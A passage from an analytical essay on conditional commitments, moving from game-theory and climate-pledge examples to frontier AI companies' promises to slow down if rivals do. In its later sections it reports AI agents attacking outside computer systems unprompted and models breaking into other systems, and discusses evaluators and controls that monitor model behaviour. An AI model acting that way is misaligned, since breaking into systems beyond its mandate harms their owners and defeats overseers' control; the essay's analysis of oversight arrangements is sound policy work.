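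Suppose someone initially favoured a 30 per cent cut. The other country might pledge 40 per cent whatever others did, or 30 per cent plus another 10 if others agreed to the same. Only the unconditional 40 per cent pledge raised the cuts people wanted at home, and the increase was slight. People wanted smaller cuts at home when the other country pledged 20 per cent plus a conditional 10 than when it pledged an unconditional 30.

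In a second experiment, people chose which of two developing countries should receive climate aid first. Making the last part of a country's pledge conditional on aid reduced support for aiding that country, unless it also promised a large cut without aid. This suggests that the typical conditional NDC, in which the unconditional part is small, makes it harder for governments to attract money.

People were more favourable to conditions in their own country's pledges. Making the last 10 percentage points of a cut conditional on others raised support by about 5 percentage points when the total cut was large, but reduced support when it was small. Aklin and colleagues suggest that people want their country to do what is necessary regardless of what others do, and want the burden beyond that to be shared. This would explain much of the disagreement between the earlier studies.

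But the surveys do not show that conditional offers fail in negotiations. The hypothetical pledge depended on what "other countries" agreed to, so respondents could not tell whether their country's agreement would be enough to trigger it. They also learned that scientists thought an average cut of 30 per cent was necessary, and may have judged pledges against that number instead of against each other. Nobody had to pay for the cuts they favoured, whereas the students in Zurich could lose money by reciprocating. A specific offer between two governments might have more effect, especially on officials and businesses that follow the talks closely.

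### Is free riding the main obstacle?

Some political scientists doubt that countries are waiting for one another to act. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Aklin and Mildenberger argue that conflict between winners and losers within each country explains climate politics better than free riding between countries does. A coal company loses from a carbon price whether or not other countries adopt one. If such companies have enough political power, a foreign promise will not change their government's policy, but the government may act without any promise if their opponents are more powerful.

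The surveys give this argument some support, because many voters would act even if others did not. Evidence that governments don't respond to one another supports it less than it may seem to, because a lack of reciprocity can't rule out free riding. In the four-party example, a selfish party free rides by giving nothing whether the others give 0 or 30. A better test would be whether countries make larger cuts under a binding agreement than they would choose alone.

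Free riding can still matter when countries adopt climate policies unilaterally. In the two-country example, each country contributes something without an agreement out of self-interest, but together they contribute only two-thirds of the efficient total. Domestic politics can determine how much a country does alone, while free riding keeps it from doing more.

The two problems can also reinforce each other. The Australian business groups that opposed a higher target might have opposed it even if other advanced economies had moved first, but they would have found it harder to complain about those economies. A condition can therefore help a government at home if its opponents are really worried about competitors, but it will do little if they are only using competitors as an excuse.

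### When to go first, and how far

The safest first step is one whose domestic benefits at least match its cost. Parry's estimates suggest that local benefits alone could have justified a substantial carbon price in China, for example. A country in that position loses only some bargaining power by acting alone up to that price. Other countries would find it hard to believe a threat to withhold those cuts anyway, since making them is in the country's own interest.

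Beyond that point, a country has good reason to lead if its action will teach others something or make their cuts cheaper. New technology and untested policies are therefore better choices than more of a measure that everyone already understands. It helps if the leader resembles the large emitters it hopes to influence. A small country that adopts a strict policy can provide as much information as a large one, at a much lower total cost, but it may need partners to develop an expensive technology.

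A country should be more cautious about cutting emissions first if doing so would mainly move production abroad, or if other countries know the costs and benefits and still prefer to free ride. In either case, it does better to offer its cut in exchange for cuts by others.

Many countries can combine the two approaches by taking a smaller step without conditions and promising a larger one if others act. In the four-party example, a party could give 2 units first and promise 8 more if the other three each give 10. If the others give nothing, it ends with 8.8, compared with 4 if it had given everything. If they each give 10 and it keeps its promise, everyone ends with 16. The EU's targets of 20 and 30 per cent had this form.

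The first step has to be large enough to be convincing. Schwerhoff and colleagues consider a leader that knows whether cutting emissions is cheap enough to be worthwhile, while the follower does not. If cuts are in fact too expensive, the leader might take a token step to trick the follower into acting and then stop. In their model, the follower should believe the leader only if it completes at least this share of its full cut in advance:

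benefit ÷ (high cost − benefit).

The benefit is what each country gains from one country's full cut, and the high cost is what a full cut costs the country making it if cuts are expensive. With a benefit of 1 and a high cost of 3, the leader has to complete half of its cut first to convince the follower. A bluffing leader would then pay 1.5 and receive at most 1.5 (0.5 from its own half cut and 1 from the follower's full cut), so it would gain nothing by bluffing. If the high cost were 5, a quarter of the cut would be enough. If it were below 2, even a full cut would not convince the follower, because a bluffing leader could still come out ahead.

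In *Leading by Example Versus Leading by Conditional Commitment*, Hovi describes an experimental design that turns this combination into two binding promises. The leader states what it will give if the followers' average contribution reaches half of what they have, and what it will give if the average falls short. A computer then carries out the promise that applies. In another version, the condition depends on the smallest contribution instead of the average, so one free rider can prevent the larger payment. A government drafting such a pledge should likewise publish both numbers together, so that other countries can see how much more it will do if they act.

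## Making the promise believable

A government that publishes what it will do if others act still has to convince them that it will keep its word. A sceptic can ask four questions about any conditional promise. Will the promiser still want to act once others have met the condition? Can others tell whether they have met it? Can the promiser prevent the condition from ever being met? And what happens if someone cheats afterwards?

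### Will the party still want to act?

In an assurance problem, a party gains by keeping its promise once the others have contributed, so the promise is believable on its own. In the public goods version of the four-party example, a party gains 6 by breaking its promise, so the others have no reason to believe it if there is no penalty for breaking it.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) traces the idea of commitment devices to the economist Thomas Schelling. One of Schelling's examples is a company's right to be sued, without which it would struggle to borrow because lenders could not force it to repay. Likewise, a party in the four-party example has to arrange to lose more than 6 if it breaks its promise, and it must not be able to cancel the arrangement once the others have given.

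### Can others check the condition, and can the promiser spoil it?

Others need to be able to check the promised response as well as the condition. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to European countries with especially sound policies and less to those without them. But it had not settled what each country would otherwise receive, so, as Schelling pointed out, nobody could have told afterwards whether it had raised or cut any country's aid.

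The promiser may also prefer the condition to fail narrowly. Suppose A promises 10 units if the other three give a total of 30, and they give 29. A ends with 15.6 if it gives the 10 units anyway, and with 21.6 if it declares the condition unmet. A therefore gains by disputing a measurement or quietly encouraging one of the others to hold back a unit.

Someone other than A should decide whether the others have done enough. It also helps if A's response scales with theirs. If A had promised a third of whatever the others gave, their one-unit shortfall would leave A with 15.8, slightly less than the 16 it gets when they give in full.

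### Promises that refer to one another

If four parties each promise to give 10 if the other three do, all four keep their promises if everyone gives 10 or if no one gives anything. Some pairs of promises cannot both be kept. For example, Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's.

Their solution makes each commitment depend on the commitment the other party has chosen, never on the resulting action. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know one another's types. A spouse never does worse by hiring the flexible lawyer, and if both do, the lawyers cooperate, even though either spouse acting alone would gain by being aggressive. The equivalent for four parties is "I give 10 if the other three have signed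 this same promise". Once all four have signed, anyone who gives nothing breaks the promise.

Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-party game with a finite number of choices, a rich enough set of such devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could get if the other tried to hurt it as much as possible. This holds even though neither party has to commit. The result extends to larger groups if the others can coordinate their response to a party that deviates. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to parties with private information, who can also make their disclosures conditional.

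This result shows that full cooperation is possible but does not predict it. Mutual inaction is also a possible outcome, so the parties still have to agree on the same text, which in practice means talking first. The devices are also mathematical constructs that respond to one another's contents, and a commitment that others can't see may not influence them.

### What happens if someone cheats afterwards?

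Parties that deal with one another repeatedly can respond to cheating by ending their cooperation. In the four-party example, a party that cheats gains 6 in that round. If cooperation then ends, it gets 10 instead of 16 in every later round. Let *d* be the value it puts on the next round relative to the present one. It keeps its promise if

6 ≤ 6 × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*),

which requires *d* to be at least 0.5. If the others take longer to notice, the cheat gains 6 in each round until they do, and the required value rises.

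| Rounds of cheating before the others stop | Lowest *d* at which a party keeps its promise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

Political turnover, like impatience, lowers *d*. A government that has a 30 per cent chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care what happens after that, values next year at most 0.7 times as much as this year. It would keep a promise if others could detect cheating within a year, but not if detection took four years.

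A temporary punishment can be enough. If the others notice a breach at once and suspend cooperation for three rounds before resuming it, *d* has to be at least 0.54. For a two-round suspension, *d* has to be at least 0.62. A one-round suspension is too short to deter any party that values the future less than the present.

All of this assumes that the others would stop cooperating if someone cheated. But they would be better off continuing without the cheater, and the same temptation undermines participation thresholds.

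Patience can also make an agreement harder to reach. James Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models states that first bargain over the terms and then face the temptation to cheat. States that value the future highly are easier to hold to a deal, but they have more reason to bargain hard and delay, because they will live with the terms for a long time.

### Deposits

Refundable deposits can secure a promise to match because each party hands over, before anyone acts, the money it would lose by cheating. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes a scheme in which a neutral fund holds the deposits and returns all of them if any party fails to pay in. An earlier version, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), notes that the fund only has to refuse repayment, which is far easier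 than collecting a fine from a country that has already cheated. The fund can also make each party responsible for proving that it contributed.

If the fund is sure to catch a party that cheats, a deposit just above 6 secures a promise of 10 units. If the chance of being caught is 50 per cent, the deposit has to exceed 12, because a party that cheats loses only half of it on average. At 25 per cent, it has to exceed 24.

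A party with 10 units can't pay that without borrowing. If both the deposit and the contribution have to come from those 10 units, the most it can promise is 6.25 units when detection is certain and about 4.5 when the chance of detection is 50%. If all four parties contribute that maximum, each ends with 13.75 units in the first case and 12.7 in the second, compared with 16 for full cooperation. Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting a large contribution into steps, so that each returned deposit can back the next step. With certain detection, three steps would raise each party's total contribution to about 9.5 of its 10 units.

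In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested deposits in the laboratory. Groups came close to full efficiency when the agreement required everyone to join. Deposits were far less effective, and sometimes disruptive, when it required only some of the group, probably because a deposit puts no pressure on a party that stays out.

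*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), a later experiment, found that deposits too small to deter cheating also helped, apparently because paying them made it easier for people to coordinate. Relying on this would be risky where someone could gain a lot by cheating.

In *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, McEvoy (2013) argues that a penalty must be large enough to deter cheating and sufficiently certain to be imposed. Losing a deposit is not certain enough if a powerful country can press the fund, or its host government, to return the money. The scheme can also fail before it starts if the fund keeps a small fee, because no party then wants to pay in unless it expects all the others to do so.

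### Domestic law and outside inspection

A law can let citizens or companies sue a government that breaks its promise. A later legislature can repeal the law, but repeal is usually slow and public, which can give the other parties enough warning to remove the gain from cheating. If the other three parties see a repeal coming and stop giving in the same round, the party that leaves ends with 10 instead of 22.

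Writing a promise into law reduces the government's flexibility. Unless the law includes the condition, the government may have to keep acting after others have stopped. A law also gives little protection if nobody has the right to sue, if the courts defer to the government, or if the law leaves out the part of the promise that others care about. The EU, for example, wrote its 20 per cent target into law but not its conditional offer of 30 per cent.

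Outside inspection makes cheating more likely to be detected, and sooner, so members need less patience and a smaller deposit to make a promise believable. But someone has to pay for the inspection. In the four-party example, three parties gain 2 each by acting without the fourth. If inspection costs each member 2.5, those three lose 0.5 each, and the agreement is worthwhile only with all four. In experiments reported by McEvoy (2008), groups provided less of the public good when members could cheat and had to pay for enforcement themselves, partly because a stable coalition then needed more members and partly because many members cheated anyway. Groups provided more when everyone had to join.

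Inspectors also need the continuing consent of the party they inspect, which may withdraw it during a dispute. After UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, Iran said it would suspend a new arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). European governments were still seeking information about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A party may also want to limit access from the start to protect military or trade secrets, including those of AI companies.

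### Automatic triggers

The UN sanctions on Iran had returned through an automatic trigger. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Normally any permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions. Mishra (2025) explains in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that the "snapback" clause reversed this. Once a participant reported a significant breach, the Council had 30 days to vote to *continue* the relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions came back, and Russia and China could not use a veto to stop them.

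France, Germany and Britain reported a breach by Iran on 28 August 2025, weeks before the framework was due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran agreed to a new arrangement with the inspectors during the 30 days after the report, so the approaching deadline probably gave the Europeans some leverage, though not enough to get what they wanted.

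A trigger removes the need for a new decision to punish, which the parties may no longer have the will to make. But it can't make anyone carry out the punishment. Russia and China dispute that the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was legal, and a year later the committee that oversees the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

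This trigger also protected only one side. When the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, invoking the clause would have restored sanctions on Iran, so Iran instead resumed the activities it had given up. A trigger for a conditional commitment should release or compensate whichever party has kept its word. An automatic response also makes mistakes worse, because nobody can stop it if the evidence is wrong.

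### Irreversible steps

Schelling suggested that two countries wanting to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. If a party dismantles a plant, others don't need to trust it to keep the plant closed, at least for as long as rebuilding would take. Irreversible steps therefore need less inspection and don't depend on who wins the next election.

A party that takes an irreversible step can't withdraw it if others fail to reciprocate. That risk may help explain why Gallier and colleagues found that a ratchet did not promote cooperation. The parties can reduce it by taking small irreversible steps at the same time.

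Many promises can't be kept through a single irreversible act. A country that promises not to build a factory can still build one later, whereas destroying an existing factory can be final. Even after a party dismantles equipment, it usually still knows how to rebuild it.

### Escape clauses

Most of these devices make a promise harder to break, but an escape clause lets a party suspend or drop its promise in stated circumstances without violating the agreement. In a conditional commitment, the usual circumstance is that others have stopped reciprocating. Trade agreements have a broader version, which lets a government temporarily protect an industry when domestic political pressure becomes too strong.

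Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that governments include escape clauses because they can't predict domestic political pressure. These clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that using one carries a penalty. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly, and if it is too large, they abandon the agreement when the pressure rises.

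The prospect of losing later cooperation does not always stop a party from breaking its promise, as the four-party example shows. A party ordinarily gains 6 units by not giving. Suppose that in a rare bad round, giving would lower its payoff by an extra 8 units, so it gains 14 by not giving. If it values each round at 0.6 of the one before, losing all later cooperation is equivalent to losing 9 units today. It therefore keeps its promise in ordinary rounds but breaks it in a bad one.

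The agreement could also include a clause that lets a party skip a round for a fee. The fee has to be above 6, so that the party doesn't skip ordinary rounds too, and below 9, so that it would rather pay than break the agreement. If the fee is 7.5 and the other three parties split it, each of them ends that round with 14.5. That is less than the usual 16, but much more than the 10 they would get in every later round if cooperation collapsed.

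Evidence from trade supports the claim that an exit can make joining safer. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) studied antidumping laws, which let a government put duties on imports that it judges unfairly cheap. Countries with such laws were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. These differences remained after they accounted for countries being more likely to adopt such laws if they planned to join. The finding may not carry over fully to public goods, because a country hurt by a tariff can retaliate against the one that imposed it, whereas a country that retaliates by cutting its emissions less affects everyone.

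Governments also look for the easiest way out of a commitment. The main trade escape clause required a government to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. Antidumping duties carried no such requirement, because the government was accusing the exporter of trading unfairly. Between 1987 and 1994, governments used the escape clause 18 times and antidumping duties more than 700 times, according to Bown (2002). A drafter who attaches a penalty to one exit should check whether a party can avoid it by accusing another party.

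Such accusations are hard to judge when only the government concerned knows how much pressure it faces. Bagwell and Staiger (2005) examine this problem in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. One remedy is to bar a government from using the clause again for a set period, which gives it a reason to save the clause for serious trouble.

If a clause releases a party when others stop reciprocating, a party that wants to leave can claim that someone else cheated first. Honest mistakes can also end cooperation. If the evidence wrongly shows a shortfall in 5 per cent of rounds, and any shortfall releases everyone for good, cooperation has a 40 per cent chance of ending by mistake within ten rounds. The clause should therefore require someone other than the party that wants to leave to find that there was a shortfall. It should also let the others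 reduce their contributions in proportion to the shortfall, and restore them once the party that fell short makes up the difference.

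## What AI companies have offered to do if others do the same

Since 2018, frontier AI companies, meaning those that train the most capable models of their day, have made promises that depend on what other companies do. Few of these promises commit a company to slow down if others do. Most let the company itself judge whether the condition has been met, and some let it take fewer precautions when a rival is careless.

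### Promises made before 2026

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI expressed concern about a race to build AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building such AI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

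OpenAI promises a drastic act that would be easy to observe. The condition is much weaker, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how likely the rival is to succeed. The rival must also be ahead, so the promise rewards speed as well as care. If every company made the same promise and they all agreed on which project was both leading and trustworthy, the rest would stop. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, so the two companies seem unlikely to agree on that.

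In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. This condition concerned Anthropic's own models, so competitors could not trigger it by cooperating. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe, but not because of ordinary competition. Under a version from October 2024, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

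In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor reports that a board member described the new policy as more flexible than being tied to the mast, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". By then, at least, the promise depended on what rivals did, although the 2023 text had set no conditions for them to meet. If Anthropic had named the rivals and the safeguards it needed from them, they would have known how to keep the promise in force, and outsiders could have judged whether they had done so.

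The replacement policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic is ahead and can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only until it loses its lead. This is a weak form of matching. If the nearest rival slows down by a month, Anthropic's lead grows by about a month, and so does the longest delay its policy would support. However, Anthropic decides whether it is ahead and how serious the risk is, and a rival has no assurance that Anthropic would use the extra month to wait.

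Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and must publicly announce it. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some measures only if the rest of the field adopted similar ones.

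Such an escape clause is reasonable, since a company's safeguards prevent little harm if the public can get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere. But it only allows a company to do less. Suppose four companies have safeguards worth 10 on some scale and one of them drops to 3. The clause lets the other three fall to just above 3, subject to their own judgment of the overall risk, and does not require them to return to 10 if the fourth improves. A company that wanted to raise standards would also promise to do more if others did.

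### From a forecast to a call for pacing

The closest offer to a conditional commitment came in June 2026. The Anthropic Institute, which publishes Anthropic's work on AI's effects on society, stated that the company expects to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same.

Each part of Anthropic's statement is loosely worded. "Expects" makes it a forecast, so Anthropic would break no promise by continuing. The statement requires verification, which is more than the EU asked for in 2009, but doesn't specify who verifies or which companies count as near the frontier. "Slow or pause" covers anything from a few days' delay to a complete stop. The condition is met only once the others have acted, so if OpenAI and Google made the same statement, all three could keep their word without ever slowing down.

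In July, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to headlines collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers signed it, asking the US government to help pace AI development and back a global effort to manage the risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The companies have since used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Neither the signers nor the companies promised to do anything if the government didn't respond. But people at each company could see from the statement that many of their counterparts elsewhere also wanted to go slower, which is useful if the obstacle is an assurance problem, where each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same.

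Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned the idea into a plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The plan had three steps:

| Step | What it waits for | What Anthropic promised |
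|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | To begin now |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies | Other companies, and government help with legal obstacles | To seek agreement |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | States | To support it |

An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector with employee-like access to a company, who checks whether it keeps its safety commitments and reports incidents. Anthropic offered this access without waiting for other companies to do the same, and asked governments to require its rivals to offer it too.

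Anthropic was sensible to offer inspectors access without asking for anything in return. Any later promise to slow down will need inspectors inside each company to check it, and one company's experience can show the others whether inspectors can work there without leaking secrets. Anthropic also lost little bargaining power, because rivals value access for inspectors much less than they would value a delay.

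Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but "the details need working through". They endorsed a direction but gave no date, amount or condition that an outsider could later check. Berkowitz wondered whether the four would even agree on what "slow" meant.

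OpenAI was more definite about evaluators than about slowing down, and said it would match Anthropic. It could be definite because Anthropic had already described what it would do and committed to it, while nobody had done the same for slowing down.

### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

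According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

- controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
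- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow, but the signatories' commitments apply whether or not any laws are passed.

The accord is therefore a shared, unconditional commitment. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

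None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance. A company could double its rate of progress and still comply fully if its controls, auditor and board committee were in place. As with the Paris Agreement, nearly every important party could join quickly because joining required so little.

Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes Amodei at the meeting saying that "we can win safely", so he was still describing a race even though he was the keenest advocate of pacing. The regular meetings may be the most useful part of the accord, since the companies would need somewhere to negotiate a stricter promise.

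### A 14-day wait and a delayed training run

In late November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. It also described what Anthropic had begun to do without a law requiring it.

Anthropic's new promise was to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The law Amodei wants would set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first and allow an agency to lengthen it.

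The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that six more generations of models will pass before people lose control of AI, and that no progress happens during each wait. Under these assumptions, the waits would delay the loss of control by 84 days (6 × 14), while the proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

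Even 84 days is probably too high an estimate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, the non-profit that evaluates Anthropic, found the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If Anthropic lost all that help for 14 days, it would fall behind by about 7 days at its present pace. It would lose less than that, because its researchers could keep using older models. The wait would set Anthropic back further only if each new model sped up research by much more than the one before.

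The wording leaves some gaps too. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research aims at greater capability. The 14 days start after training, so the promise doesn't clearly cover the use of a partly trained model. Anthropic also calls the wait an experiment, which lets it stop without breaking the promise. But an embedded evaluator could report whether staff had used the model, which makes this promise easier to check than the June statement.

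The two periods resemble the EU's targets of 20 and 30 per cent, except that a rival can't trigger the 60-to-90-day wait by agreeing to it, because the wait is a proposal for legislation. Häggström assumes that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. If that is right, Anthropic would serve everyone better by publishing the condition than by leaving readers to infer it.

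A first step of 14 days is between 16 and 23 per cent of the full wait. In the leadership model described earlier, a bluffing leader takes a token step to trick others into acting. A 14-day step would be convincing in that model only if a company could lose at least five to seven times as much from the full wait as it gains from one company's waiting. That may well be true of AI companies, which compete over weeks, but only they know the figures.

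The delayed training run is a much larger concession. Anthropic put off the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied with its safety and security. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a company had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

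Anthropic also benefited from the delay. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security during that time and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic therefore had good reasons of its own to pause. The delay shows that it will give up some of its lead for safety, but not how much it would give up purely for the benefit of others.

### A pledge for individual researchers

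Individual researchers can also make conditional commitments. Under one proposed pledge, they would promise to stop work if enough colleagues at every lab signed too.

This design rightly makes each promise conditional on others having signed, so all the promises take effect together. Requiring enough signatures at *every* lab also deals with a researcher's most obvious worry, that stopping would only hand the lead to a less careful competitor.

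The same requirement gives each lab's staff a veto, as the test-ban treaty does for its 44 named states. If five labs each have a 70 per cent chance of reaching the required number, independently of the others, the chance that all five reach it is 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent. The labs' results would probably be related, because news of strong support at one lab would encourage people at the next, but the staff of a single lab that hires for enthusiasm could still block the pledge.

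A headcount may also be the wrong measure, because a few dozen people who run the largest training projects matter more than hundreds who don't. The pledge could take effect while those projects continue under people who refused to sign. And a walkout would slow research less as AI becomes able to do more of it.

The promise to stop work is fairly easy to check, since colleagues will notice who has stopped. Signing is risky because an employer that sees the names could dismiss or sideline signers long before the pledge takes effect, so an organiser would have to keep the names sealed and publish only the totals. The pledge also needs terms for returning to work. Without them, signers would have to either stay away for good or decide for themselves when they had done enough.

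### Which of these offers bind anyone

The table shows what an outsider could identify as a breach of each of the main offers.

| Offer | What it depends on | Who judges | A clear breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A trustworthy rival being close to success | OpenAI | Competing on after admitting that a rival qualifies |
| Anthropic's pause, 2023 | Its own safeguards falling behind | Anthropic | Training on after admitting that they have |
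| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A rival releasing a riskier system | OpenAI | Relaxing safeguards without saying so |
| Anthropic Institute, June 2026 | Others verifiably slowing | Not settled | None |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Nothing | The evaluators | Refusing them access |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing | Each company's auditor and board | Having no outside auditor |
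| 14-day wait, November 2026 | A new model advancing the frontier | Anthropic, with evaluators watching | Using the model for capability research on day 10 |

The promises became easier to breach as they became less conditional. Every promise that specified a clear act and an outside check applied regardless of what the company's rivals did. Nobody could break the only offer to slow down if others did too.

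Even a company that clearly broke its commitment would usually suffer little beyond embarrassment. California is a partial exception, because since January 2026 its law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A promise in a framework therefore has some legal force, unlike one in a blog post or charter. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty per violation is also less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September.

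### The "race to the top" and whether rivals matched

Anthropic's case for acting first rests on what Amodei calls a race to the top. A company that adopts a responsible practice attracts people who care about that practice. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that the first company publishes, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

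In the four-party example, a party loses 0.6 on each unit it gives. If better recruits and more loyal customers were worth more than 0.6 per unit, every party would give regardless of what the others did. The argument is sound for any practice with rewards that large. Recruits may well choose an employer because it lets inspectors in, but it is much less clear that they or customers would reward a company for having a weaker model than its competitors for six months.

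The history fits that distinction fairly well. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic's in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. But the promise to pause, the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy, did not put enough pressure on rivals for Anthropic to feel able to keep it.

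Embedded evaluators are the best recent case. Besides OpenAI's statement, the White House accord, which came 17 days after Amodei's first essay, called for all six signatories to have an outside auditor or evaluator. Amodei counts the accord as advocating similar steps. Its requirement is looser than Anthropic's promise of continuous access that extends to how it trains its models, because an auditor who assesses whether controls work may visit only once a year. The accord also followed a run of incidents in which companies' models had broken into outside systems, so the White House might have asked for auditors anyway.

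There is less evidence that companies are matching each other on speed. Altman had said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could make confident safety decisions, which removes one source of pressure to hurry. This is a real sacrifice, but it does not limit how OpenAI trains models. Anthropic went public that November and so took on that pressure. Its stock was up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not regard the delay as a disaster.

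Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, because a company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads, but taking the lead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's progress speeds up its rivals more than its example makes them careful, the safety practices they copy from it don't make up for the acceleration.

### Sacks's challenge

Many critics doubt that the companies want to slow down. Berkowitz reports that on the evening of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down immediately, before any law required it. If they refused, Sacks would take their call for pacing as a bid for "regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to shape rules in their own favour. A company with billions in revenue can afford audits and evaluators far more easily than a newcomer can.

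Häggström makes a similar demand, but without the condition that others reciprocate. He argues that if a company believes it may be on track to destroy the world, it should take any chance to delay that. Other writers have been debating this position, which they call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

The companies can answer that a sincere party facing free riders behaves the same way. In the four-party example, a party ends with 4 if it gives alone and 16 if everyone gives, so it would vote for a rule that binds all four but still refuse to go first. A company seeking rules that hurt its smaller rivals would also call for a law and decline to act alone, so refusing Sacks's dare doesn't show whether a company is sincere. Amodei adds that a pause would be undesirable even if it were feasible, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits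 of AI are great. But his essay says Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, which is another condition that only Anthropic can judge.

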